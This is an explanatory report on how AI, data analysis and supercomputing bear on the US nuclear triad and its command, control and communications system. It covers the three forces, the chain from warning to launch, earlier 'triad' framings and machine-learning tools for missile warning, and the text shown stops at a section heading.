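# AI, Data Analysis and Supercomputing in the US Nuclear Triad and Its Command System

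## The nuclear triad and how its forces are commanded

The nuclear triad is the three forces the United States can use to deliver nuclear weapons over long distances: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bomber aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, defines the triad the same way. All three forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a network of sensors, command centres, aircraft and radio links that warns the president of an attack and carries the president's orders to the crews. Some officials call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the triad.

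Artificial intelligence, large-scale data analysis and supercomputing affect the triad mainly through the systems that support its three forces: missile warning, communications, planning, tracking enemy weapons and simulating warheads. The purpose of the forces and the process by which a warning leads to an order determine what computers could improve or damage in these systems.

### Deterrence and the second strike

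*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines nuclear deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable consequences in return. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate after the worst attack the adversary could launch, an ability called second-strike capability. This capability depends less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many would survive and whether anyone could still order their use.

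An attacker hoping to escape retaliation would target the other side's nuclear forces before its cities, a strategy known as counterforce. This requires knowing where the targets are and striking them accurately, because a hardened silo can withstand all but a very close explosion. The United States maintains this capability. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes budget documents that attribute "hard target kill capability" to the modernised submarine missile, and describes a new fuze for ICBM warheads that appears to adjust the height of the explosion for the same purpose.

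Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Two hostile countries can be stable as long as each is sure it could launch a second strike. Once one suspects that the other could find and destroy most of its weapons, it has a reason to build more and, in a crisis, to fire early. A new sensor or a better algorithm can therefore undermine stability even if neither side's intentions change.

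### The three legs

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, 1,770 of them deployed. Roughly 100 of the deployed weapons are bombs at European air bases, and the rest belong to the triad. In its last declaration under New START, the arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026, the United States reported 1,419 warheads as of March 2023. This figure is lower partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were stored at its base.

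| Leg | In service, early 2026 | Deployed warheads (estimate) | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 Minuteman III, in 450 silos | 400 | Sentinel, from the early 2030s |
| Submarines | 14 Ohio-class boats with Trident II missiles | 970 | 12 Columbia-class boats; the first could arrive as late as March 2029 |
| Bombers | 46 nuclear-capable B-52H and 19 B-2A | 300, stored at bomber bases | At least 100 B-21, which replace the B-2; the B-52 stays |

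The land-based missiles allow a fast response because they stand ready in their silos, in constant contact with their crews, and can launch within minutes of an order. The Air Force divides them among three bases, in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and five launch control centres run each squadron of 50 silos. That layout dates from the early 1960s, when two people underground watched over each group of ten, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : avant son premier vol, le missile nucléaire Sentinel passe un test* (2026).

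Silos cannot move, so an opponent knows where every one of them is. Supporters of the ICBM force see this as a strength. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that an attacker would have to use a near-prohibitive share of its best weapons on the missile fields, whereas without them a few warheads could destroy the bombers at their bases and the submarines in port. The numbers lend this some support, since aiming two warheads at each of 450 silos would take 900, about half of what Russia had deployed in January 2026. But the submarines already at sea would survive in either case, and the argument does not address the main weakness of silos. Because the missiles cannot be hidden, they may have to be launched on warning alone, before the incoming warheads land, a practice called launch under attack. Kristensen and colleagues point out that putting a better missile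 in the same kind of silo does not solve this problem.

The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) describes Sentinel as a full replacement of the Minuteman III missile, its launch systems and its command infrastructure. The Air Force first planned to keep the old copper cabling and refurbish the silos. Kristensen and colleagues report that it must now replace more than 7,500 miles of copper with fibre-optic cable. In October 2026 it announced a shift from reusing the old launch sites to building new ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The Department of Defense put the cost at $141 billion in 2024, about 81 per cent above the original projection. The first flight test should take place in 2027, and the last Minuteman III may stay in its silo until 2052. The Air Force's 2023 plan also cut the number of launch centres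 from 45 to 24, which could leave fewer crews, each responsible for 18 or 19 silos and monitoring them through digital equipment.

Submarines help the US nuclear force survive an attack. Of the 14 Ohio-class boats, eight are based in Washington state and six in Georgia, and between eight and ten are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas at any time, with about 90 warheads each. An attacker who destroyed every silo, every bomber base and both submarine ports would still face some 360 to 450 warheads from those boats. US second-strike capability therefore depends more on submarines than on the other legs of the triad, and so on the assumption that nobody can find the boats.

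The Columbia class should make that even harder, because an electric motor will turn the propeller in place of noisy mechanical gears. The reactor will need no refuelling during the boat's life, and each boat will carry 16 missiles, compared with 20 on an Ohio today. The first boat is 17 months behind schedule and will need about three years of sea trials after delivery, so Kristensen and colleagues doubt that it can begin its first patrol in 2031 as planned. The Navy is preparing to extend the lives of up to five Ohio-class boats to cover the gap.

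Bombers add flexibility because a president can disperse them, send them towards an opponent as a signal, and call them back, which is impossible with a ballistic missile. They carry no nuclear weapons in normal times, but ground crews can load a B-52 with up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 with up to 16 nuclear bombs. Their visibility makes them useful for signalling. In March 2024 a nuclear-capable B-52 flew up the Gulf of Finland towards St Petersburg and turned away at the edge of Russian airspace. However, Kristensen and colleagues warn that task forces mixing nuclear-capable and purely conventional B-52s could lead an opponent to misjudge which kind of signal it is seeing. On the ground, bombers are the most exposed leg of the triad. They are concentrated at three bases, so crews practise scattering to smaller airfields.

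### The parts of NC3

The Department of Defense assigns NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning for the use of weapons, supporting decision-making, directing the forces once the president has decided, and keeping those forces trained and maintained. Cortino and Murphy add that these functions would become less distinct in a crisis, as people worked under time pressure with conflicting information.

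The NC3 system must always be able to carry out a presidential order, even after a nuclear attack has wrecked part of it, and it must never allow a launch without one. These requirements pull the design in opposite directions, since the first calls for extra routes for sending an order and the second calls for extra locks and checks. Every proposal to add software to NC3 has to be judged against both.

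No one planned the system as a whole. Its first large piece was a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, finished in 1957 to watch for Soviet bombers. That same year the Soviet Union developed a missile that those radars could not detect and that could reach the United States in less than half an hour. The Air Force built different radars in response, and in the 1970s it put infrared satellites into orbit. Later additions came one programme at a time, from separate services. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and Cortino and Murphy put the number of components at more than 250. With so many parts, a single "AI upgrade" of NC3 is hard to imagine, although the exact count depends on where one system ends and the next begins. Since 2018 the STRATCOM commander has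 been responsible for the whole enterprise.

NC3 satellites and radars give warning of an attack. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska are the main fixed command posts. In case an attack destroys them, the Air Force flies the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president or the defence secretary could direct forces, and the Navy flies the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines. Telephone lines, undersea cables, radios and hardened satellites connect all of these to the crews. Nearly all of this equipment is due for replacement, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Department of Defense to spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034. The new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services, and Cortino and Murphy question whether all of these would keep working after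 the kind of damage NC3 is meant to withstand.

### From a warning to a launch

If another country fires a long-range missile at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes of lift-off. That signal disappears when the motor burns out, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then pick up the missile as it coasts through space.

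In the assessment stage that follows, the warning system collates the reports, and officers judge whether an attack on North America, US assets or allies is under way. They rely on "dual phenomenology", the requirement that two independent sources using different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, agree. Sunlight on high cloud, for example, may fool an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo. The rule guards against the failure of one sensor, but offers less protection against a fault in the computers and screens that handle both streams of data.

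If the assessment stands, duty officers bring the president into a conference with the secretary of defense and senior commanders. Planners have already prepared the strike options in a war plan called OPLAN 8010-12, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as "a family of plans" directed against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The options include limited strikes, and the plan also draws on conventional weapons. The president can choose one of the options, ask for something else, or wait.

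The president alone decides. The law does not require a vote in Congress or the agreement of the secretary of defense or any general; the others in the conference only advise. This sole authority keeps nuclear weapons under civilian control and allows a quick response. But nobody has to confirm the president's judgement, even if it is mistaken or badly informed, so the quality of the information and advice the president receives matters a great deal.

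To order a nuclear strike, the president proves his or her identity with a secret code. A command centre then puts the order into a short coded emergency action message and sends it to silos, bombers and submarines by several routes at once. The crews compare codes in the message with codes they already hold. A match shows that the order is authentic, but not that the warning behind it was true. In a missile launch centre, two officers must then act together to fire. If the underground centres stop responding, officers aboard an E-6B can launch the missiles from the air, and London Loves Business' *US tests nuclear missile launch system as replacement for ageing Minuteman fleet* (2026) reports that a crew did so with an unarmed Minuteman III in November 2025. If the president wants to act before incoming warheads arrive, all of these steps must be completed within the warheads' flight time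 of less than thirty minutes.

### Computing terms, and what each kind suits

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the start. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked the air-defence centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighter aircraft. Its automation was rule-based, meaning that engineers specified in advance what the machine should do with each kind of input. Such a program always gives the same answer to the same input, and an investigator can trace a wrong answer to a particular line of code, but the program fails when something happens that its engineers did not foresee.

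In machine learning, a programmer supplies many examples instead of rules, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. The method suits tasks where examples are plentiful and rules are hard to write, such as recognising an object in a satellite image or predicting which part of an aircraft will fail next. Its weakness is that it can give a wrong answer with high confidence when data differ from the examples it was trained on. The reason for the error can be hard to find because no one wrote the rule the model follows.

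A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text to predict the next words. It can summarise reports, search documents, draft plans and answer questions, so it could be used for decision support, which is software that gathers or ranks information for a human decision-maker. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which is a serious defect when the reader has only minutes to check them.

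Large-scale data analysis is a broader term for combining and searching more records than people could read, with or without machine learning. It is suited to comparing radar tracks, images, intercepted signals and maintenance logs from many sources, which may together reveal a useful pattern that no single record shows. Supercomputing refers to the type of machine used, one in which thousands of processors share a very large calculation. The classic nuclear use is simulating how a warhead's materials behave. This involves solving known physics equations and need not involve AI, although the same hardware can also train an AI model.

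The distinctions matter because a headline about "AI in nuclear command" may refer to any of these, including decades-old automation. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to the development and operation of many NC3 systems around the world. They report a common assumption that these tools are used mainly for predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking this assumption.

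## How the idea of the triad has been widened

Since 2001, officials and commentators have extended the word "triad" to cover much more than land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Some of the wider versions include data, computing or AI. They differ greatly in authority. One was official policy approved by the president, while others come from a magazine article or a senator's remarks at a hearing.

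The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States built the original triad's three kinds of delivery vehicle largely because each military service wanted part of the nuclear arsenal. The Department of Defense argued only later that their different strengths improved deterrence. *The New Triad* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2009) makes that argument more precise by stating that any one of the three forces could inflict unacceptable damage by itself, and that no surprise attack or single system failure could disable all three at once. These two properties, independent retaliation and redundancy, are a useful test for anything that people propose to call a leg of the triad.

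### The New Triad of 2001

In December 2001 the Department of Defense sent Congress a review of US nuclear policy. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, used his foreword to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Report* to announce a "New Triad" with three corners:

- offensive strike systems, both nuclear and non-nuclear
- defences, both active and passive
- a "revitalized defense infrastructure" that could supply new weapons in time to meet new threats

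Rumsfeld wrote that the existing missiles, submarines and bombers would keep a vital role but would be "just part of the first leg". Frankel and colleagues list what else the corners contained. The strike corner included precise long-range conventional weapons, special operations forces and offensive information operations. The defence corner had active defences, meaning interceptors against missiles and aircraft, and passive ones such as concealment, hardened buildings and civil defence. The infrastructure corner covered laboratories, factories, testing and their staff.

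Even the broadest official version of the triad treated information systems as support for its corners, not as a corner of their own. Rumsfeld described command and control, intelligence and planning as binding the other parts together. He expected "exquisite" intelligence about an adversary's intentions and capabilities to let the United States adjust its forces in time and strike more precisely, and faster planning to give it an advantage in a crisis. Data analysis and AI would fit among these supporting functions today.

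Rumsfeld argued that the New Triad would make the country less dependent on nuclear weapons. Defences would reduce reliance on the threat of retaliation, and conventional weapons would take over some nuclear tasks. Deployed strategic warheads could then fall to between 1,700 and 2,200. This argument reflected doubt about whether nuclear threats still worked against smaller opponents. As Frankel and colleagues explain, a regional power might have more at stake in a local war than the United States did, and might not believe that a president would respond with such a destructive weapon. The threat of a precise conventional strike would be easier to believe.

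The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Implementation Plan* (2003), a formerly secret document from February of that year, recorded the president's approval of the review, divided the work among Pentagon offices and called for a strategic plan for the New Triad by September. Some of the assignments concerned computing. The Air Force had to fund changes to STRATCOM's war-planning system so that it could produce additional strike options during a crisis, and "automated decision support" was among the intended features. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had to look for ways to use computational advances from the nuclear weapons programme in its models of weapon effects. These were instructions for future work and do not show what STRATCOM later fielded.

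### Why the New Triad fell out of use

The New Triad attracted less debate at first than other parts of the review. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, published one of the more sympathetic early studies. CSBA's *The Nuclear Posture Review* noted that critics were arguing mostly about whether the review would increase reliance on nuclear weapons. It also considered how the new mix of capabilities might strengthen the security of the United States and its allies.

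The New Triad's costs soon proved hard to trace. In *Military Transformation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called on the Defense Department to identify New Triad spending more clearly and develop a long-term investment approach. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the auditors found the Pentagon had overlooked $156 billion in programmes essential to the concept. Without a complete figure, Congress could not easily judge whether the country could afford all the parts.

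Frankel and colleagues made the most detailed case against the concept. They thought its worst flaw was that it mixed nuclear and conventional weapons in one corner of the triad. They argued that leaders may find it easier to use nuclear weapons if planners treat them as larger conventional ones. Russia or China might also regard a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as grounds for a nuclear response, and neither could tell whether an approaching Trident missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead. STRATCOM's planning gave some grounds for these concerns. In 2003 the command began CONPLAN 8022, a plan that combined both kinds of weapon against urgent targets linked to weapons of mass destruction. It declared the plan operational in 2005, but it was no longer in effect by 2008.

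This objection depends partly on a wider view of nuclear strategy. Frankel and colleagues wanted the United States to reserve nuclear weapons for extreme threats from nuclear states, and they thought conventional weapons only weakened deterrence of nuclear attack. Someone who shared Rumsfeld's doubts about the credibility of nuclear threats would find the mixture less alarming.

They also objected that much of the New Triad did not exist. In 2009 the conventional weapon meant to strike anywhere on the globe was still a proposal. The Navy had suggested putting conventional warheads on two missiles aboard each Trident submarine, but the idea had little support elsewhere. Details of the "responsive infrastructure" were sparse. Missile defences did exist, but estimates of their performance varied widely. A Pentagon undersecretary told Congress in 2003 that they would probably work "in the 90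 percent range" against a North Korean attack, while outside scientists put the success rate in tests below 50 per cent. Frankel and colleagues conceded that the department had always presented these components as works in progress, but they worried that leaders might rely on them too early.

A third complaint remains more relevant than the first two because it concerns the idea rather than the state of the hardware in 2009. Nobody had a rule for deciding what belonged in the New Triad. If offensive information operations counted, it was unclear whether all of cyber warfare did too, or every satellite that supported command and intelligence. Frankel and colleagues wrote that the concept needed "a logic for stopping". Adding AI raises the same problem, since the armed forces can put software into almost everything they own.

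Frankel and colleagues urged the Obama administration to scrap the New Triad. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, used the word in its old sense when it called missile submarines "the most survivable leg of the U.S. nuclear Triad". When Frankel and colleagues reissued their paper in 2016, they added that few references to the New Triad remained in government or academic writing. They attributed the confusion to the idea's origins among a small group of Pentagon policy staff, who had not tested it enough on the commanders, legislators and public it would affect. The term appears to have fallen out of use, and there is no sign that their criticism caused this.

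### NC3 as the "fourth leg"

The New Triad placed command systems between its corners, whereas the phrase "fourth leg" ranks them equally with the weapons. Sylvia Mishra, who works on nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, explains in the research organisation's *Q&A* (2025) that the name reflects NC3's role in connecting all three forces to the president at all times.

Politicians and commanders use the phrase too. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* (2025) records the October 2025 hearing for Correll, a career submariner nominated to lead STRATCOM. Senator Deb Fischer, who presided, told him that she and Senator Angus King refer to NC3 as the fourth leg, and that modernising it was at least as important as modernising the other three. Correll agreed, saying "you can think of it as the fourth leg of our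 triad".

Both used the phrase to argue for priority, not to announce a change of policy, at a time when Congress is also paying for new missiles, submarines and bombers. NC3 may need that argument made for it because it does not belong to one service. Correll told the committee that the Air Force provides about two-thirds of its systems and the Navy the other third, whereas each weapons programme has the backing of a single service.

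However, the image is misleading as a description of how the forces work. A country that lost its bombers could still retaliate with submarines, but if it lost NC3 completely it might be unable to order any retaliation. Fischer made much the same point when she said that a president who cannot communicate with the nuclear forces has lost deterrence. NC3 therefore fails both parts of the test, because it cannot inflict damage by itself and all three legs need it, so it does not serve as a backup. Mishra's other comparisons, to a "nervous system" and a foundation, suit it better.

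The boundary of this "leg" is also uncertain. Mishra counts about 204 systems in the nuclear command enterprise, while the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250. Whether AI is "in NC3" can therefore depend on whether a satellite or intelligence feed counts as part of the system. Mishra says that AI is already present in many capabilities that *feed into* NC3, especially for identifying and tracking threats. She expects the most integration in warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", which means revising the target list as new intelligence arrives. She names no particular systems, so her account is informed testimony about a general pattern and cannot establish what any one command post uses.

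### Proposals from outside government

Other writers have used the word "triad" for weapons that are not nuclear. *America Needs a New Strategic Triad to Face the 21st Century* (Stavridis, 2019), written after drones struck Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, described an emerging triad of unmanned vehicles, offensive cyberstrikes and special forces. Stavridis, a retired US admiral, emphasised how cheap these were. Only a rich state with advanced technology can build a nuclear triad, but the low-cost drones used in the Saudi attack had cut the daily global oil supply by 5 per cent. Small states, terrorist groups and even drug cartels could acquire similar tools.

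Stavridis meant his three parts to work together. Special forces might, for example, plant malicious code in an important network or guide a drone to its target. He wanted the United States to defend itself against this combination and to build its own version for deterrence, while accepting that traditional nuclear deterrence would matter "for some time to come". Despite its title, the proposal was only partly new, since the strike corner of the 2001 New Triad had already included special forces and information attack. The weapons can deliver force, but his evidence is limited to disruption. Knocking out an oil plant is much less severe than the retaliation that makes a nuclear attack irrational, and Stavridis does not show that an opponent would fear the two in the same way.

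Barry Pavel and Christian Trotti, then at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, came closer to treating AI as part of the nuclear balance. In *New Tech Will Erode Nuclear Deterrence. The US Must Adapt*, published by Defense One in November 2021, they argued that a revolution was under way in "strategic forces", by which they meant capabilities that affect the decision to go to war at all. The technologies they saw driving it included AI and autonomous systems, high-performance data analytics, hypersonic missiles, missile defences, quantum sensors and cyberweapons. They warned that together these might one day let an attacker disable all three legs, although they acknowledged that nobody could do this yet.

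Pavel and Trotti therefore wanted the Pentagon to replace the nuclear review with a broader Strategic Posture Review. It would assess which capabilities could survive an enemy attack, which targets they should threaten and where to base them, and it would seek a new form of stability with Russia and China. They recommended continuing to modernise all three legs rather than trading them for the new forces. They also recommended resisting pressure to drop a leg, because a technology that threatened one would probably not threaten the others at the same time. The Pentagon nevertheless issued another Nuclear Posture Review in 2022, which, Mishra notes, listed adaptive nuclear planning among the functions of NC3.

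The "AI triad" is a different kind of idea, despite the similar name. Ben Buchanan introduced it to policymakers in a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The paper summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is computing power, algorithms and data. Buchanan's example was GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text, and ran a model with around 175 billion adjustable numbers on powerful computers for days.

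Buchanan's triad is a framework for thinking about AI policy and does not cover nuclear forces. Its logic is also close to the opposite of the nuclear triad's. An AI model needs all three ingredients, so a developer with excellent algorithms but no data has nothing to train on, whereas the legs of the nuclear triad can stand in for one another. Buchanan's later experience bears only on AI. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that events since he joined the White House in 2021 had confirmed the central importance of computing power to AI.

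| Version | What it adds | Delivers force or supports it | Who uses it, and with what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Triad, 2001 | Conventional and information attack, defences, defence infrastructure | Both | The Department of Defense, with presidential approval; rare by 2016 |
| "Fourth leg" | NC3 | Supports it | Senators, Admiral Correll and analysts, informally |
| New strategic triad, 2019 | Unmanned vehicles, cyberattack, special forces | Mainly delivers it | Stavridis, in a magazine article |
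| "AI triad", 2020 | Nothing; it describes algorithms, data and computing power | Neither | Buchanan, in a policy paper on AI |
| "Strategic forces", 2021 | AI, data analytics, hypersonic missiles, defences, cyberweapons and others | Both | Pavel and Trotti, in an opinion article |

### What is official in 2026

Of these versions, only the New Triad was ever official policy, and it did not mention AI. Current STRATCOM statements use "triad" for only the three delivery forces. In March 2026, Correll, by then the commander, gave the Senate his posture statement, the command's yearly account of its forces and needs. In the remarks STRATCOM published, he spoke of the capabilities provided by "each leg of the triad, coupled with assured" NC3. He had accepted the "fourth leg" label at his nomination hearing, but his formal wording placed NC3 alongside the triad rather than within it.

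AI appears in official accounts mainly as part of NC3's modernisation. Major General Brandon Parker, STRATCOM's director of global operations, said in September 2025 that this work would incorporate data analytics, automation, machine learning and AI "to aid operators", according to U.S. Strategic Command. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said that the Pentagon was replacing all three legs of the triad while also modernising NC3, fielding advanced conventional weapons, and integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Correll thus listed AI separately from NC3 but still outside the triad, along with the conventional weapons that Rumsfeld had put in the same corner of the triad as nuclear ones.

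GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Correll using much stronger language about data at a defence intelligence conference in Florida, where he said, "We have to treat data as a strategic weapon, not a byproduct." The rest of the speech suggests he meant that the military should make better use of data, not that STRATCOM now ranks it with missiles. He complained that separate agencies and commands keep intelligence to themselves and that promising programmes often fail to mature. He wanted analysts to combine information from many sources and AI to flag changes earlier, and he said that AI would not replace people in key decisions. He also predicted that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI would gain a "possibly existential advantage", but that is a claim about AI's importance, not about the structure of the force.

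### Whether AI could be a leg

AI lacks the properties that made the original three forces legs of the triad. It cannot retaliate by itself, because although a program could help choose a target or plan a route, a missile or bomber would still have to do the damage. Even a fully automated launch system would fire the same missiles from the same silos. AI also would not provide a reserve if an attacker destroyed the other forces, because it would have nothing left to direct.

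Adding AI could even weaken the triad's redundancy. If all three forces depended on the same model or data stream, one error or successful cyberattack could affect all three. Correll told the Florida conference that adversaries already try to compromise hardware, software and firmware to shape or delay decisions.

The best case for counting AI as a leg of the triad comes from Pavel and Trotti's definition, which is based on a capability's effect on the decision to go to war. An AI system that reliably found submarines would change that decision even though it carried no warhead. But a good satellite or breaking an enemy's code can do the same, so under this definition the list of strategic forces would have no obvious end. The New Triad had the same problem. AI can be very important to deterrence without being a leg, as NC3 already is.

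The choice of word could affect which weapons a government keeps. Frankel and colleagues feared that officials would think the New Triad's new systems were replacing existing weapons, and would therefore let those weapons decline or accept treaty limits that were too low. A government that counted AI as a leg of the triad could make the same mistake by giving up submarines or missiles for software, which cannot strike back.

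## Machine analysis of missile warning data

The most obvious use of machine learning in NC3 is missile warning, because the sensors already produce more data than people can read. Errors in missile warning are unusually dangerous, since every later decision in a nuclear crisis starts from the warning system's reports. Machine learning models might reduce those errors but could also weaken the independent checks that have stopped false alarms in the past.

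### How sensor data become a warning

The first data come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's booster. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the older systems mainly watch from about 22,000 miles up, where each satellite stays above the same region. The Pentagon is now adding at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, partly because hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, do not follow the predictable arc of a ballistic missile.

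The new satellites do a lot of processing on board before anyone sees the data. A computer picks out possible missiles in the raw infrared images and links successive detections into a "track", which records the object's position, motion and brightness. It then converts the track into a standard message and sends it to the ground. GAO notes that low orbit makes this work harder. The satellite moves fast relative to the surface, so its software has more trouble separating a missile from background clutter, and the satellite can watch any one area for only about ten minutes.

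The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado handles satellite warning data on the ground. In September 2025 it accepted new processing software from the FORGE programme, which will eventually serve both the old satellites and the new ones. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent command in the Space Force, said the software would improve speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattack, but its announcement did not mention AI.

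Ground radars then provide a second view based on different physics. The main early-warning radars must track many objects at once, distinguish between types of vehicle, and calculate where each came from and where it will land. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes their operation as semi-automatic. Software does the calculations, while trained crews set priorities and make a final check.

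The next step is correlation, or working out whether the satellite and the radar are tracking the same object. Software compares the data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and generates an alert when the data exceed them. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the US system already applies the two-sensor rule (dual phenomenology) at this stage, so a single sensor system cannot trigger an alert.

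People still assess the warnings. Analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, check whether the satellite detection is genuine and whether radar supports it. They also check the calculated trajectory and target. They inform military and political leaders if they believe the threat is real, and otherwise stop the notification. Hruby and Miller report that Russia instead sends its leaders an automated warning, while the duty officer can argue through a separate channel that the system should not pass it on. Russian leaders might therefore receive a false alarm and an officer's objection at about the same time.

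### What is automated and what is planned

Most of the known automation in missile warning analysis follows written rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then sends the result to human operators for validation. Rules suit this task because the physics of a ballistic missile's flight after its motor stops is well understood, and engineers can test the calculations against thousands of known flights.

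Machine learning has a clearer role in combining data from different sources. NORAD's Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that NORAD previously kept in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner say this has helped operators assess threats faster. But their account comes from NORAD's own reports and does not establish how much Pathfinder contributes to a judgement about a nuclear missile attack.

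The best-documented machine-learning project aims to remove false missile tracks. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new software uses dozens of features of each track, including speed, altitude and motion, to classify it as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events.

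That would greatly reduce the work, but still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The lack of missed missiles is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study contained only about 80 real events if its mix of tracks matched that of daily operations. Software that misses 3 or 4 per cent of real missiles in the long run could still find all 80 by chance. A "real event" here means any real missile, including one fired in a test or a distant regional war, so the study did not measure whether software could recognise an attack on the United States.

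Hiding tracks that the software considers false would save operators more time, but they could not correct a mistake without seeing the track. Sodders describes reducing the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, was more cautious, telling the trade publication C4ISRNET that the system would label a doubtful track but still present it to an operator for a decision.

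The Space Force expected to accept the software by early 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that satellite ground stations would start using it that year. These plans do not confirm that the software was used. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still discussed what the technology could do "if successful".

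A more ambitious project, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, is at an earlier stage. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for the software in September 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that it should combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence, and produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. It would attach confidence scores to its alerts, which could support an analyst, a person supervising the process, or an automated workflow.

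The Defense Innovation Unit acknowledged that existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping their threat models current. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the unit also wants high-confidence notifications even when data is degraded, which is demanding because poor data should normally make a system less certain. Companies will demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, so a good result would not show how well the products handle classified warning data.

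Hruby and Miller cite testimony to Congress in February 2020 by General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command. To gain speed, he favoured having a person "on the loop" for nuclear missile detection, who would supervise the machine and could intervene but would not have to approve each step.

Experts disagree about how far advanced AI has already been integrated into the nuclear system. Saltini and colleagues think integration is highly likely to be under way, based on STRATCOM's stated priorities and AI companies' work with US nuclear laboratories. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote two months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he nevertheless considered its use in adjacent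 systems "all but certain". The laboratory partnerships concern research, so they are weak evidence about warning systems. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as AI, since missile warning has used rule-based AI for decades.

### What learned models could add

A learned model could help classify a launch. Hruby and Miller suggest comparing its infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. If the signature looked nothing like that of any missile known to be based there, analysts would have a reason to doubt it. A close match would make a genuine launch more likely, but it would not reveal the missile's purpose, because a test flight and the first missile of an attack could look the same for several minutes.

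Models could also combine a faint satellite track with other intelligence, such as images of the launch site and intercepted signals, before radar could detect the missile. For hypersonic missiles, they could estimate the likely targets by comparing the first part of a flight with many possible paths. The estimate should improve as the flight continues, but waiting leaves leaders less time, so designers would have to decide how much certainty to require before raising an alert.

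Some warning signs appear before any launch. Crews may move mobile launchers out of their garages, submarines may leave port in unusual numbers, and support vehicles may gather at a missile base. A model trained on months of satellite images could learn the normal pattern and flag a change days before a person noticed it. Hruby and Miller cite a news report that the United States was developing a system to detect launch preparations. However, an unusual pattern is ambiguous because an exercise or a defensive alert can involve the same movements as preparation for an attack.

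Machine learning could also monitor the warning equipment itself. Agahi argues that it could detect unusual readings caused by a failing sensor and alert operators that the warning may be false. This is a more promising task for machine learning than recognising an attack, because ordinary operations provide many examples of working equipment and at least some of faults.

### Why attacks are hard to learn

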